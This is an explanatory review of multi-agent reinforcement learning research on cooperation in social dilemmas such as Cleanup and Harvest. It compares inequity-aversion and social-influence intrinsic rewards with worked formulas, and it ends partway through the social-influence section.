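# Cooperation without task-specific rewards: choice-maximising helpers, inequity aversion and social influence compared

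## Why self-interested learners fail to cooperate, and what an intrinsic reward changes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and takes an action, which changes the surroundings, and it receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which usually gives a probability for each action based on what the agent observes. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely. The agent maximises its return, which is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards discounted. At a common discount factor of 0.99 per step, an apple eaten 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of an apple eaten now, and one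 eaten 300 steps from now counts for about 0.05.

Researchers usually model several agents acting in one environment as a Markov game, in which the next state and each agent's reward depend on the current state and on all the agents' actions. Often each agent sees only the area around itself. Extrinsic reward comes from the environment for doing the task, such as one point per apple. Intrinsic reward is computed inside the agent and based on a general motive such as curiosity. A curious agent, for example, gets a bonus for reaching situations that it predicts badly.

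Agents that maximise only their own extrinsic reward often fail to cooperate, even when cooperation would leave them all better off. A designer can reward cooperative acts directly, for example with one point per tile of river cleaned, but must then work out which acts are cooperative in every new task. The alternative is to give agents a general motive and hope that cooperation follows. Three such motives that researchers have tried are increasing another agent's choices, avoiding unequal rewards, and influencing what others do.

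### When defecting pays

The classical model of the problem is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. It has four payoffs: R for each player if both cooperate, P for each if both defect, S (the "sucker" payoff) for cooperating with a defector, and T (the temptation payoff) for defecting against a cooperator. The game is a social dilemma if R is greater than both P and S, if 2R is greater than T + S (so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other), and if at least one of two further inequalities holds. The first, called greed, is T > R, which means that a player gets more by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating with one. The second, called fear, is P > S, which means that a player gets more by defecting against a defector than by cooperating with one.

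| Game | R | S | T | P | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | fear |

The payoffs in the table come from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), by Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, who thought such games too simple. In real life, people act over long periods with partial information, watch what others are starting to do, and can be more or less cooperative. Leibo and colleagues therefore defined the sequential social dilemma, a Markov game in which cooperation and defection are properties of whole policies rather than single actions. To test whether a game qualifies, an experimenter sorts policies into cooperating and defecting ones by some measured behaviour, plays them against each other, and checks whether the resulting R, P,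 S and T satisfy the inequalities. The sorting needs a cut-off because cooperativeness comes in degrees.

In Gathering, one of their test games, two agents collect apples that reappear after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits take the rival out of the game for a while. After 40 million steps of training, the agents fired often where apples were scarce or where a rival stayed out for a long time, and less where apples were plentiful. When training changed the rate of firing, the rate nearly always rose, even though hits themselves earn no reward.

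### Cleanup and Harvest

Most of the evidence on larger groups comes from two grid games with five agents, whose rules Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) describe in detail in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. In both games, an agent gets 1 point for eating an apple and can fire a fining beam, which takes 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target. Each successful fine therefore lowers the collective return (the extrinsic reward of all agents added up over an episode) by 51 points.

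Cleanup is a public goods game: someone has to pay a private cost to provide what everyone uses. Apples grow in an orchard, at a rate that depends on a river in another part of the map. On each step waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40% of the river, and at that level no apples grow at all. Agents can remove waste with a cleaning beam, for which they get no reward, and while they stand at the river they cannot eat. Each episode starts with the river saturated, so nobody earns anything until somebody cleans. (The authors' appendix gives the chance of a new apple as 0.125x, with x as the saturation of the river. Read literally, that would make apples more frequent as waste builds up, the reverse of what their main text describes, so x presumably ought to fall as the waste rises.)

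Harvest is a commons game, in which each agent has an incentive to use up a shared resource. An eaten apple can grow back only if other apples remain within two grid steps of it. The chance of regrowth per step is 0.05 with three or more apples nearby, 0.02 with two and 0.005 with one, which means average waits of 20, 50 and 200 steps. An agent that takes the last apple in a patch gains one point, but no apples grow there again for anyone, itself included, until the game resets at the end of the 1,000-step episode.

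Games with the same name often have different rules in different papers, so raw scores are a poor basis for ranking methods across papers. Hughes and colleagues don't penalise an agent for missing with the fining beam, while other versions penalise every shot. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) describes a Cleanup in which each cleaning shot reduces the agent's reward by 1, and a hit from the fining beam removes the target for 25 steps as well as fining it. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) includes a harder Cleanup in which the cleaning beam fails half the time.

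### Reading a Schelling diagram

A two-by-two table can't show the payoffs of a five-player game, so researchers use a Schelling diagram instead. The horizontal axis shows how many of the *other* players cooperate, and two curves show a player's payoff for cooperating and for defecting. Wherever the defection curve is higher, a self-interested player does better by defecting. The game has the fear property if the defection curve is higher at the left, where few others cooperate, and the greed property if it is higher at the right, where nearly everyone else does. The game is a dilemma because the right-hand end of the cooperation curve, where everyone cooperates, is still higher than the left-hand end of the defection curve, where nobody does. It must also be higher than the left-hand end of the cooperation curve, where one player cooperates alone.

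People playing Cleanup supply a worked case. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, had groups of five play it, and counted as a cooperator anyone who spent at least 76 steps of an episode cleaning. These are the average numbers of apples per player at the two ends of the diagram:

| | No other player cooperates | All four others cooperate |
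|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 150.0 | 372.2 |
| Player defects | 109.6 | 465.5 |

Defecting yields 93 more apples than cooperating in the right-hand column, so the greed condition holds. The fear condition does not, because defecting yields 40 fewer apples in the left-hand column, where a person who cleans alone at least gets something to eat. Everyone cooperating (372.2) is far better than everyone defecting (109.6), which meets the remaining requirement for a social dilemma. The players chose their own roles, so differences in skill may have distorted the payoffs in this diagram.

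The 2018 experiments avoided that by restricting what some agents could do. In Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues took the cleaning beam away from some agents and gave the rest a small group reward. In Harvest, they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. Their Cleanup diagram has the same shape as the human one, as does the one in *OpenSocialJax* (2026). For that paper, Guo, Fang and colleagues had a language model play every agent and told it in each case to care either about the group or only about its own score. In their version of Harvest, defecting earned more reward however many others cooperated, so both greed and fear were motives to defect. That makes Harvest worse than Cleanup for a lone cooperator. Even with two agents, the loss from mutual defection is large. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) puts the payoff at about 0.3 per agent per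 step when both hold back, and about 0.06 when both strip the field and stun each other.

### Why independent learners end up there

Researchers usually train agents in these games by independent learning, in which each agent has its own network and experience, and adjusts its policy to raise its own return. Such an agent treats the others as part of the environment. As Leibo and colleagues point out, it does not reason about how the others are learning, so it experiences their changes in behaviour only as an environment that keeps changing. It cannot work out that its own free riding is teaching the others to stop cleaning.

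Hughes and colleagues name two difficulties. The first is collective action, where the group has to reach a joint pattern of behaviour that no single agent can bring about by changing its own policy. The second is temporal credit assignment, which means linking an action to consequences that come much later. Both games make the second problem severe. A free rider gets its apple at once, while the damage from a dirty river or a bare patch comes later, falls on all five agents, and mixes with the effects of the others' actions. Discounting makes this worse, since at 0.99 per step a loss 300 steps ahead counts for only about 5% as much as an immediate one.

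Training results confirm this. The plain learners in the 2018 experiments found no socially beneficial outcome in either game, and Hughes and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most multi-agent learning algorithms still do not cooperate in Cleanup at all. In the version of Harvest where a beam puts agents in time-out instead of fining them, earlier work summarised in *Gossip Agents* (2026) found that agents first explore, then overharvest until returns collapse, and finally learn to knock each other out of the game. The apples then grow back because fewer agents are harvesting, so the outcome can look sustainable if judged only by how long the orchard lasts, even though no agent is showing restraint.

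The failure does not seem to come only from how slowly such networks learn. Agents able to reason about the future may see the collapse coming, but that does not give them a reason to be the ones who hold back. Guo and colleagues put eight large language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, into extended versions of both games with hidden rules, in teams of five copies of the same model. Each team played five trials of up to 400 steps, and the models carried their own notes from one trial to the next. Every team exhausted the Harvest orchard in every trial. Claude Opus 5.5 kept it going for much longer than the others because it inferred that it should wait for apples to regrow, but from the third trial on nearly all of its agents concluded that waiting was not worthwhile when others stripped the patches anyway. In Cleanup, fewer agents did the work as the trials went on. For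 Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 the total amount of cleaning stayed high, which looks like division of labour. For four other models both cleaning and returns dropped, which looks like free riding. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." With three random seeds per game, the evidence for differences between models is thin. The evidence that foresight does not prevent the collapse is stronger, since no team of any model saved the orchard.

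### What an added motive does to the game

An intrinsic reward changes what the agent maximises without changing the rules of the game. It therefore moves the curves in a Schelling diagram that plots total reward, extrinsic plus intrinsic. With the human numbers above, any internal penalty on free riding worth more than 93 apples would put the cooperation curve on top at the right-hand end and eliminate greed, while the payoffs in apples would stay the same.

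The timing of an intrinsic reward may matter as much as its size. The reward can arrive as soon as an agent gets ahead of the others or changes what another agent does, hundreds of steps before the river clogs. Hughes and colleagues compare their fairness term to an early warning system. Because the agent receives this earlier signal, it no longer has to discover how taking an apple now leads to a collapse much later.

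One can fairly object that these intrinsic rewards are not general. In their 2025 paper, Hughes and colleagues observe that researchers often choose intrinsic terms by hand, knowing what will help the agent complete a particular task, and that such a term is mathematically the same as reward shaping, the old practice of adding hints to a reward. Even a term named after a psychological motive can be a hint about one game, such as Cleanup. A general term should work, with the same settings, in games that its designers did not have in mind.

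### Helping, sharing and competing

Papers on "cooperative" agents deal with at least three different situations, and success in one says little about the others.

In pure assistance, one agent has a goal and the other exists only to help. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, call the agent with the goal the leader. In one of their grid worlds, an apple lies behind a door that stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. The helper has no apples of its own to collect, so it gives up nothing by standing there and faces no dilemma. The problem is hard because the helper is not told what the leader's goal is.

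Training agents on the group's total reward gives them all the same reward, so their interests coincide. The remaining difficulties are coordinating and telling who contributed. An agent can collect the shared reward while doing nothing, which the literature calls the lazy agent problem.

Cleanup and Harvest are mixed-motive games, in which each agent has its own reward and the agents' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. Only mixed-motive games give an agent a constant incentive to exploit the others and make it possible to lose by cooperating. Showing that a helper reliably opens doors therefore doesn't test whether it would clean the river in Cleanup while others eat.

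### What "without a task-specific reward" can mean

The phrase covers three claims of different strength.

In the strictest sense, "without task-specific rewards" means that the agent receives no task reward at all. The choice-maximising helper of Franzmeyer and colleagues meets this definition, because it is rewarded only for the variety of states or actions open to the leader, never for the leader's success. The leader's own policy, however, may well have been trained with ordinary rewards, so the system as a whole may still depend on task reward.

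A weaker claim is that the agent keeps its own task reward and adds a general social term. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), agents generally still get a point per apple, plus an influence reward for actions that change what another agent does next. They get no reward specifically for cleaning and don't need access to other agents' rewards.

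In a still weaker case, the agent keeps its own reward and adds a social term that it can compute only by seeing what the others earn. In Hughes and colleagues' version of inequity aversion, for example, an agent loses reward when its recent earnings differ from those of the others, which it observes at every step. This doesn't require anyone to specify the cooperative task, but each agent must be given the others' earnings. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, object that a reward is a private signal that rarely exists outside simulations. Carmakers, for instance, have no reason to share their vehicles' objectives with one another. In their method, each agent learns to predict its own reward and applies that prediction to what it sees happen to the others. This works most directly when an event is worth the same to every agent, as getting an apple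 is in these games.

### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Choice and influence both need a way of being measured, and the measures come from information theory.

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities, or equivalently the variety of possible outcomes. It is calculated in bits as H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible outcomes. If an agent at a fork goes left or right with probability 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two actions. If the agent goes left with probability 0.9, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, and if it always goes left, the entropy is 0. Entropy doesn't measure how good the outcomes are, so an agent choosing at random between two worthless corridors also has an entropy of 1 bit. Franzmeyer and colleagues use the entropy of the leader's future states, or of the leader's next action, to measure how much choice the leader has.

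Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. One can think of it as the average extra surprise for an observer who expected the second set when the first was true. It is zero only if the two are identical, and it generally changes if they are swapped. If the agent at the fork goes left or right with equal probability overall, but goes left with probability 0.9 after a companion has stepped left, the divergence of the new probabilities from the usual ones is about 0.53 bits. Jaques and colleagues compute their influence reward in this way. They compare the probabilities of another agent's actions, given what the rewarded agent did, with the average of those probabilities over the actions the rewarded agent might have taken.

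Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the companion steps left or right equally often, and the agent follows it nine times in ten either way. Knowing the companion's step then cuts uncertainty about the agent's step from 1 bit to 0.47, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. This equals the divergence just computed because mutual information is that divergence averaged over everything the companion might do. Empowerment, a measure of an agent's control over its surroundings, is the largest mutual information between the agent's actions and its future state that any way of choosing those actions could give.

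## Agents that dislike unequal rewards: the 2018 Cleanup and Harvest experiments

The fairness term that Hughes and colleagues gave their agents in 2018 comes from experimental economics. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, Fehr and Schmidt (1999) tried to explain puzzling behaviour in laboratory games. People exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets, but not when they bargain with one other person. They free-ride when cooperation is voluntary, yet they cooperate stably once they can punish free riders, even though punishing lowers their own payoff. Fehr and Schmidt could explain all of this by assuming that some people care about equity and the rest are selfish. The rules of the game then determine which type dominates the outcome.

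### The 1999 utility function

In a group of N players who earn payoffs r, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where each sum runs over the other players. The first sum adds up how far player i is behind everyone who earned more, and its weight α sets the strength of disadvantageous inequity aversion (envy). The second adds up how far player i is ahead of everyone who earned less, and β sets the strength of advantageous inequity aversion (guilt). Dividing by N − 1 averages over the other players, so that penalties don't grow merely because the group is larger.

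Suppose five players earn 10, 10, 10, 2 and 2, with α = 5 and β = 0.05. A low earner is 8 points behind three players, so its envy penalty is 5/4 × 24 = 30, which is 15 times its payoff, and its utility is 2 − 30 = −28. A high earner is 8 points ahead of two players, so its guilt penalty is 0.05/4 × 16 = 0.2, which is only 2% of its payoff, and its utility is 10 − 0.2 = 9.8.

In the same example, an envious player would give up some of its own reward to punish a higher earner. If a low earner uses the fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest on a high earner, the low earner loses 1 point and the high earner loses 50, so the payoffs become 10, 10, −40, 1 and 2. The punisher's utility rises from −28 to about −23.3, even though it has 1 point less and the group has lost 51 points.

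Guilt works differently. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) applies the function to the payoffs of a two-player dilemma, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection keep their original values because neither player is ahead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma tabulated earlier (R = 3, S = 0, T = 4, P = 1), exploiting a cooperator is now worth 4 − 4β, which is less than 3 if β is above 0.25, so enough guilt eliminates greed. Fear remains because a player who cooperates with a defector gets 0 instead of 1, and guilt doesn't change the payoff of a player who is behind. Envy increases the fear by lowering the 0 to −4α. Enough guilt therefore turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which a player does best to cooperate only if the other one does.

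*From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) recounts that Fehr and Schmidt assumed β ≤ α and 0 ≤ β < 1. The upper limit makes sense because a player who is ahead of everyone and throws away a point loses 1 in payoff but reduces their guilt by β, so a player with β above 1 would throw away points just to feel less guilty. The lower limit was a simplification, since Fehr and Schmidt believed that some people like being ahead.

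### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

The function needs one payoff per player, but a Markov game gives each agent a reward at every step. Comparing rewards step by step would be nearly useless in Cleanup. An agent eats nothing on most steps, so one that had just eaten all the apples would look equal to one that had been cleaning all along. The cleaner would then look greedy on the step when it ate an apple.

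Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards. Each agent j has a trace e, updated at every step t by

eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

where γ is the discount factor and λ is a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how fast old rewards fade. The traces replace the payoffs in the two penalty terms, and the agent's reward at each step is whatever it just earned minus the two penalties. All the agents can observe all the traces.

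Hughes and colleagues don't report their λ. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, use 0.9 with a discount factor of 0.99, so a trace keeps 0.891 of its value at each step. An apple loses half its weight in about six steps and 90% of it in about twenty. The trace therefore reflects only a small part of a 1,000-step game, and an agent that spends twenty steps at the river is treated as having earned almost nothing.

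Smoothing also means that a weight that looks negligible in the five-player example can have a substantial effect in the Markov game. An apple stays in the trace after it is eaten, so it reduces the agent's reward again on each later step for as long as the agent remains ahead. Because the trace keeps 0.891 of its value from one step to the next, these penalties add up to about 9.2 times the first one. For an agent ahead of everyone, a β of 0.05 therefore removes roughly 0.46 of each apple's value, and above a β of about 0.11 the penalties exceed the apple's value.

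### What guilt and envy did in each game

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with A3C, a standard policy-learning algorithm, running 24 copies of the game in parallel. The agents learned independently, and each saw a 15-by-15 area around itself. The baseline was the same algorithm without the fairness term. The researchers measured collective return, equality (one minus the Gini coefficient, a common index of inequality) and sustainability (the average step at which rewards arrive). In Cleanup, they also measured how much waste the agents removed.

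Hughes and colleagues tried many values of α and β and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Although both weights are nonzero, each agent probably had only one penalty, because the graphs show guilty and envious populations separately and the text discusses them as different kinds of agents. They never say that they set the other weight to zero. If they did, a guilty low earner in the five-player example would have a utility of 2, and an envious high earner would have a utility of 10.

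In Cleanup, guilt led agents to cooperate, but envy did not. When all five agents had guilt, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's collective return was well above the baseline. The agents achieved this without fines. The group cooperated only if a large proportion of its members had guilt.

In Harvest the pattern reversed. Five guilty agents did only slightly better than the baseline in collective return, apples eaten and sustainability, while just one envious agent among five helped much more. That agent fined the others when they pulled ahead, which they tended to do by overharvesting, and they learned to harvest less.

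Hughes and colleagues call the envious agent's policing "grossly inefficient", because the fines used up a huge part of what the group gained from the extra apples. Envy therefore looks much better when measured by the number of apples or by sustainability than by collective return, which is the relevant measure for a designer who cares about total reward.

To test whether the timing of the penalties mattered, Hughes and colleagues delayed them. The delay removed the benefit of guilt in Cleanup and of envy in Harvest, which supports their view of inequity aversion as an early warning system. But the test doesn't completely isolate the effect of timing, because the delay also made the penalties harder to learn from for a second reason. An agent can see the current traces, so it can learn which situations bring a prompt penalty, but a delayed penalty no longer matches what the agent sees when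 it arrives.

### Three games with buttons

Hughes and colleagues also checked that their agents, with smoothed traces, still behaved like the people Fehr and Schmidt described. In the Dictator game, a laboratory subject decides how much of a sum of money to give an anonymous stranger. A selfish player would give nothing, but most subjects give between 10% and 50%. The agents played three versions of this game in a grid world, where two players in separate rooms could affect each other only by pressing a button.

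| Game | Starting apples | Effect of the button | Who pressed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate | all in the left room | the left player sends all its uneaten apples to the right room | guilty agents |
| Give | twice as many on the left | the left player adds apples to the right room at no cost to itself | guilty agents |
| Take | twice as many on the left | the right player destroys the left player's uneaten apples | envious agents |

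The baseline agents did not press the buttons, as expected of selfish players. Guilty agents pressed theirs significantly more often, even in Dictate, where pressing could only reduce their own extrinsic reward.

The Take game reveals the most about envy. When the envious agent pressed the button, it gained no apples and the other agent lost its own. The two became more equal only because one became poorer. In Harvest, the same readiness to destroy helps everyone because part of what the fined agents lose is the reward for overharvesting, but the envy term itself does not ensure this benefit.

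### Why each penalty suits one game

The informal explanation is based on what an agent can do to remove its penalty. In Cleanup, a guilty agent can clean, which makes more apples grow for the others and narrows its lead. An envious agent can fine those who eat apples, but this doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, agents cooperate by leaving apples alone. Guilt gives only a noisy signal for this because it depends on the exact arrangement of the apples, which changes quickly. A fine comes at the moment an agent overharvests, so it discourages overharvesting directly.

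Hughes and colleagues also give a formal argument, which covers only the short term. Suppose that over a short stretch of play a defector earns d and a cooperator earns a smaller amount c, whatever the others do. In a large group of N players with x cooperators, the average payoff is d − (d − c)x/N. A cooperator is below average and feels no guilt. A defector is above average by (d − c)x/N, so its payoff after guilt is

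d − β(d − c)x/N

The more players cooperate, the guiltier a defector becomes. Cooperating is better once βx/N is greater than 1, which is possible only if enough others already cooperate. (Here β stands for guilt, but the appendix by Hughes and colleagues swaps the letters and uses α.) According to Hughes and colleagues, the earliest behaviour agents learn includes several cooperators in Cleanup but not in Harvest.

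This argument fails for realistic values of β. Since x/N can't exceed 1, β must be greater than 1, which is outside Fehr and Schmidt's range and more than twenty times the value that worked best. With c = 1, d = 2, β = 0.05 and everyone else cooperating, a defector still gets 1.95 and a cooperator 1. The Prisoner's Dilemma above needed a β of only 0.25 because exploiting a partner there gained 1 point and opened a gap of 4, whereas in the short-term model the gain and the gap are the same size.

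The argument may still hold once the smoothed traces are included. With steady earnings, they multiply the guilt weight β by 1/(1 − γλ). A β of 0.05 is then large enough if γλ is above 0.95, which requires a λ of about 0.96 or more when the discount factor γ is 0.99. With the λ of 0.9 that Demir and colleagues use, the effective weight is 0.46, and defecting is still more rewarding in the short term. So whether the argument applies to the 2018 agents depends on their λ, which Hughes and colleagues don't report. Even with a lower λ, guilt could still help by reducing the temptation that the long-term consequences have to outweigh.

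Envy lowers cooperators' payoff because they earn less than average, and this loss is proportional to the share of defectors. Fines lower defectors' payoff, and in the model this loss is also proportional to that share. If defectors lose enough more from fines than cooperators lose from envy, cooperating gives the higher payoff when few players cooperate but not when many do. This would explain why envy can get cooperation started in Harvest, where agents learn to defect first.

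The assumption that fines fall mainly on defectors is weak. Hughes and colleagues give two plausible reasons for it. Avoiding the punisher may itself be cooperative in Harvest, and punishers have reason not to fine each other because they risk retaliation. But the envy term penalises an agent whenever another agent is ahead of it, however the other got ahead, and a fine of 50 can leave its target far behind and therefore envious too.

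Later experiments support the part of the argument about Cleanup. Mohamed and colleagues reran the 2018 method with PPO, a newer learning algorithm, and used trial runs to choose the weights for envy and guilt. In Cleanup with three agents, and again with seven, they selected 0 for envy and 0.03 for guilt. Five inequity-averse agents produced 964 apples per episode, compared with 248 for plain PPO.

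The evidence for Harvest is mixed. Mohamed and colleagues used a version with seven agents, in which the inequity-averse agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. Their average collective return was −1,935, with a 95% interval of ±4,576 over eight training runs, so the size of the loss is very uncertain. Nash welfare, a geometric mean of the agents' returns that drops towards zero if any agent ends up with nothing, gives a clearer result. It was 0.2 for the inequity-averse agents and 30.1 for plain PPO, with narrow intervals for both. Demir and colleagues, by contrast, found that inequity aversion beat a plain learner in a Harvest with ten identical agents. In their version the beam removes its target for 25 steps and carries no fine. The results may differ because an exchange of shots lowers the agents' returns much less there. Neither experiment repeats the most striking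 result of 2018, in which a single envious agent policed four ordinary ones.

### Exploitation by selfish partners

Hughes and colleagues admit that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", citing the need for a mostly guilty population as evidence. Guilt restrains only the agent that has it. A selfish agent that joins a guilty group can eat the apples that grow because the others clean, with no penalty for getting more than they do.

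The same problem can arise without inequity aversion. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) describes agents that give a fixed weight to their partner's outcomes in a Prisoner's Dilemma. When an agent with a weight of 0.6 played one with a weight of 0, the first cooperated, the second defected, and the first scored 5 points less per round. Predicting the partner better doesn't solve this, because the agent still has a fixed motive to cooperate even when it foresees the defection.

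One remedy would be a motive that switches on and off. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a language-model agent with such a motive. In a repeated game for profit, the experimenters made the agent's opponent defect in the sixth round. The agent retaliated with a move of 5.0, where maximising profit alone would have meant about 4.7, and the paper's equations account for the difference with an inequity-aversion weight of 1. When the opponent backed down a round later, the agent went back to cooperating, which implies a weight of 0. This is weak evidence for the motive, because the weight is calculated from the move it is supposed to explain. The 2018 agents lack such a switch, since their weights stay the same whoever they are playing with.

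### Judging others by what they have already earned

The second limit Hughes and colleagues mention is that their agents react to outcomes without using predictions, which is a known problem in environments with a lot of randomness. Mohamed and colleagues found a more specific version of this problem in Cleanup. An agent that has just cleaned the river has a low trace, even though apples are about to grow for it. An agent that has just eaten therefore appears to be far ahead, and it stops eating if the guilt penalty is strong. In the trial runs, groups with strong penalties harvested nothing, and a weak penalty was selected. This fits the calculation above, in which a fairly small β made an apple not worth eating.

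Their remedy is a look-ahead. Each agent already has a network that estimates how much reward to expect from a given situation, and it now applies that network to the other agent's situation and adds the result to the other's trace. A cleaner gets credit for the apples it can expect. In the version where agents also estimate one another's rewards instead of seeing them, the look-ahead doubled the number of apples in Cleanup. The average number of apples per episode, with 95% intervals, depended heavily on the size of the group:

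| Agents in Cleanup | Plain PPO | Inequity aversion with observed rewards | Inequity aversion with estimated rewards and look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 373 ± 206 | 820 ± 37 | 664 ± 213 |
| 5 | 248 ± 198 | 964 ± 107 | 1,353 ± 93 |
| 7 | 313 ± 193 | 345 ± 296 | 1,006 ± 133 |

With seven agents, the 2018 method was no better than having no fairness term, even though Mohamed and colleagues tuned the weights separately for each group size. With five agents, those using the look-ahead version also shared the apples much more evenly, and the poorest got 252 apples, compared with 96 under the 2018 method.

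The look-ahead depends on a full view of the map, which all the agents in the table had. When Mohamed and colleagues restricted them to a 15-by-15 window, the size that the 2018 agents had, agents without memory produced no apples with the look-ahead, while the 2018 method still produced 573. Agents that observed the true rewards also harvested nothing once the look-ahead was added, so the estimated rewards didn't cause the failure. The value network was estimating the value of positions in parts of the map that the agent couldn't see, and the agents reacted to leads that didn't exist.

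*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* changes the utility function itself. (It appeared online in July 2026, but its header is for a 2022 conference, so it may be older than the other extensions.) It replaces past rewards with returns from the current step onwards, and combines an agent's own return with those of the others in a single formula. For two agents this is

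u = (w · own^ρ + (1 − w) · other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where w sets how selfish the agent is and ρ how much it minds inequality. Take returns of 9 and 1 with w = 0.5. At ρ = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, 5. At ρ = −1 it gives 1.8, and as ρ falls further it approaches 1, the return of the poorer agent. Unlike guilt and envy, this utility always rises when either agent gains, so an agent never improves it by destroying something. The paper reports higher collective reward and more equality than with either plain learners or inequity-averse agents, in both Cleanup and Harvest.

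### Agents that are not equal to begin with

The third limit is that the designer has to choose, before training, how many agents should be guilty or envious. Hughes and colleagues call this mix an additional hyperparameter and warn that it matters most in games where the players' outcomes are asymmetric. This weakens the claim that inequity aversion is a general motive. In their experiments, different motives worked better in Cleanup and Harvest, so a designer facing a new game would have to know what kind of dilemma it is or find out by trial and error.

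Demir and colleagues tested unequal rewards by training ten agents in Harvest, five earning 1.5 points per apple and five earning 0.5. A low-reward agent falls behind even if all ten behave identically, so its envy penalty keeps growing. With an envy weight of 3 and a guilt weight of 0.05, the low-reward agents stopped moving and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. The high-reward agents harvested sustainably, so the group scored well on sustainability even though half its agents were inactive.

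The underlying mistake is to treat a difference in rewards as a difference in behaviour. Demir and colleagues give the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If this prisoner betrays a loyal partner, he gets five years and the partner gets three. Comparing only the sentences makes the betrayer look like the one treated unfairly.

Their main correction is to rescale each agent's trace by the lowest and highest values it has reached, so that 0 is the worst that agent has done and 1 is the best. On the rescaled payoffs, the betrayer is at 1 and the betrayed partner at 0. They also give each agent's penalties their own weight, which is larger for agents that affect the environment more. Finally, they let agents pass on estimates of how the others are doing, so that no agent needs constant access to everyone's rewards. With these changes,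 both types of agent in the unequal Harvest kept harvesting and fired less.

Demir and colleagues compare only the full set of changes with the original method, so their results don't show how much each change contributes. They also had to choose the individual weights in advance. In Harvest, the weights were 4 for low-reward agents and 6 for high-reward ones, and in a two-player coin-collecting game they ranged from 4 to 13.5. The corrected method therefore handles unequal agents partly because its preset weights already reflect which agents are unequal. They suggest learning these weights during training as a next step.

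## Agents rewarded for influencing others: the 2019 experiments

An inequity-averse agent has to know what the others earn. Jaques and colleagues, a team that included Hughes and Leibo, wanted a social motive that works without this knowledge. In their paper, which first circulated in 2018 and appeared at a machine learning conference in 2019, an agent's reward at each step is

r = α · e + β · c

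where e is the extrinsic reward, c is the influence reward, and α and β are weights that the designer sets. (They are unrelated to the envy and guilt weights that use the same letters.)

### Computing the influence reward

Suppose agent k acts and agent j then responds. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the probabilities of j's possible actions, given what k actually did.
2. Replace k's action with another that k could have taken in the same situation, and work out j's probabilities again. Do this for several alternatives.
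3. Average these sets of probabilities, weighting each by how likely k was to take the action in question. The result describes how j would behave if it took no account of k.
4. Measure the Kullback-Leibler divergence of j's actual probabilities from that average.

With several other agents, k's reward is the sum of its influence on each:

c = Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

where D is the divergence, aₖ and aⱼ are the two agents' actions, and sⱼ is what j observes. Only k's action varies in the comparison. What j sees and what it remembers from earlier steps stay fixed, so k gets no credit for something j was going to do anyway.

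As an example, let k move half the time and stay half the time. If k moves, j goes right with probability 0.9, and if k stays, j goes right with probability 0.2. The average is 0.55. When k moves, its reward is

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.55) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.45) ≈ 0.29

and the same calculation for staying gives about 0.26. The unit is the nat, which replaces the bit when the logarithms are natural ones (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

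The calculation doesn't involve j's reasons for going right. As long as the probabilities are the same, k earns 0.29 nats whether it moved out of a doorway and j walked through to an orchard, or it moved towards j with its fining beam ready and j fled.

### Why the average reward is mutual information

In a given situation, the mutual information between the two agents' actions is

I = Σ p(aₖ, aⱼ) · log [ p(aₖ, aⱼ) / (p(aₖ) · p(aⱼ)) ]

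summed over all pairs of actions. The joint probability p(aₖ, aⱼ) equals p(aₖ) · p(aⱼ | aₖ). Substituting this cancels p(aₖ) inside the logarithm and leaves

I = Σ p(aₖ) · { Σ p(aⱼ | aₖ) · log [ p(aⱼ | aₖ) / p(aⱼ) ] }

The part in braces is the divergence k receives for taking action aₖ, and the outer sum averages it over k's actions, weighted by how often k takes each one. So k's expected influence reward is the mutual information, about 0.28 nats in the example.

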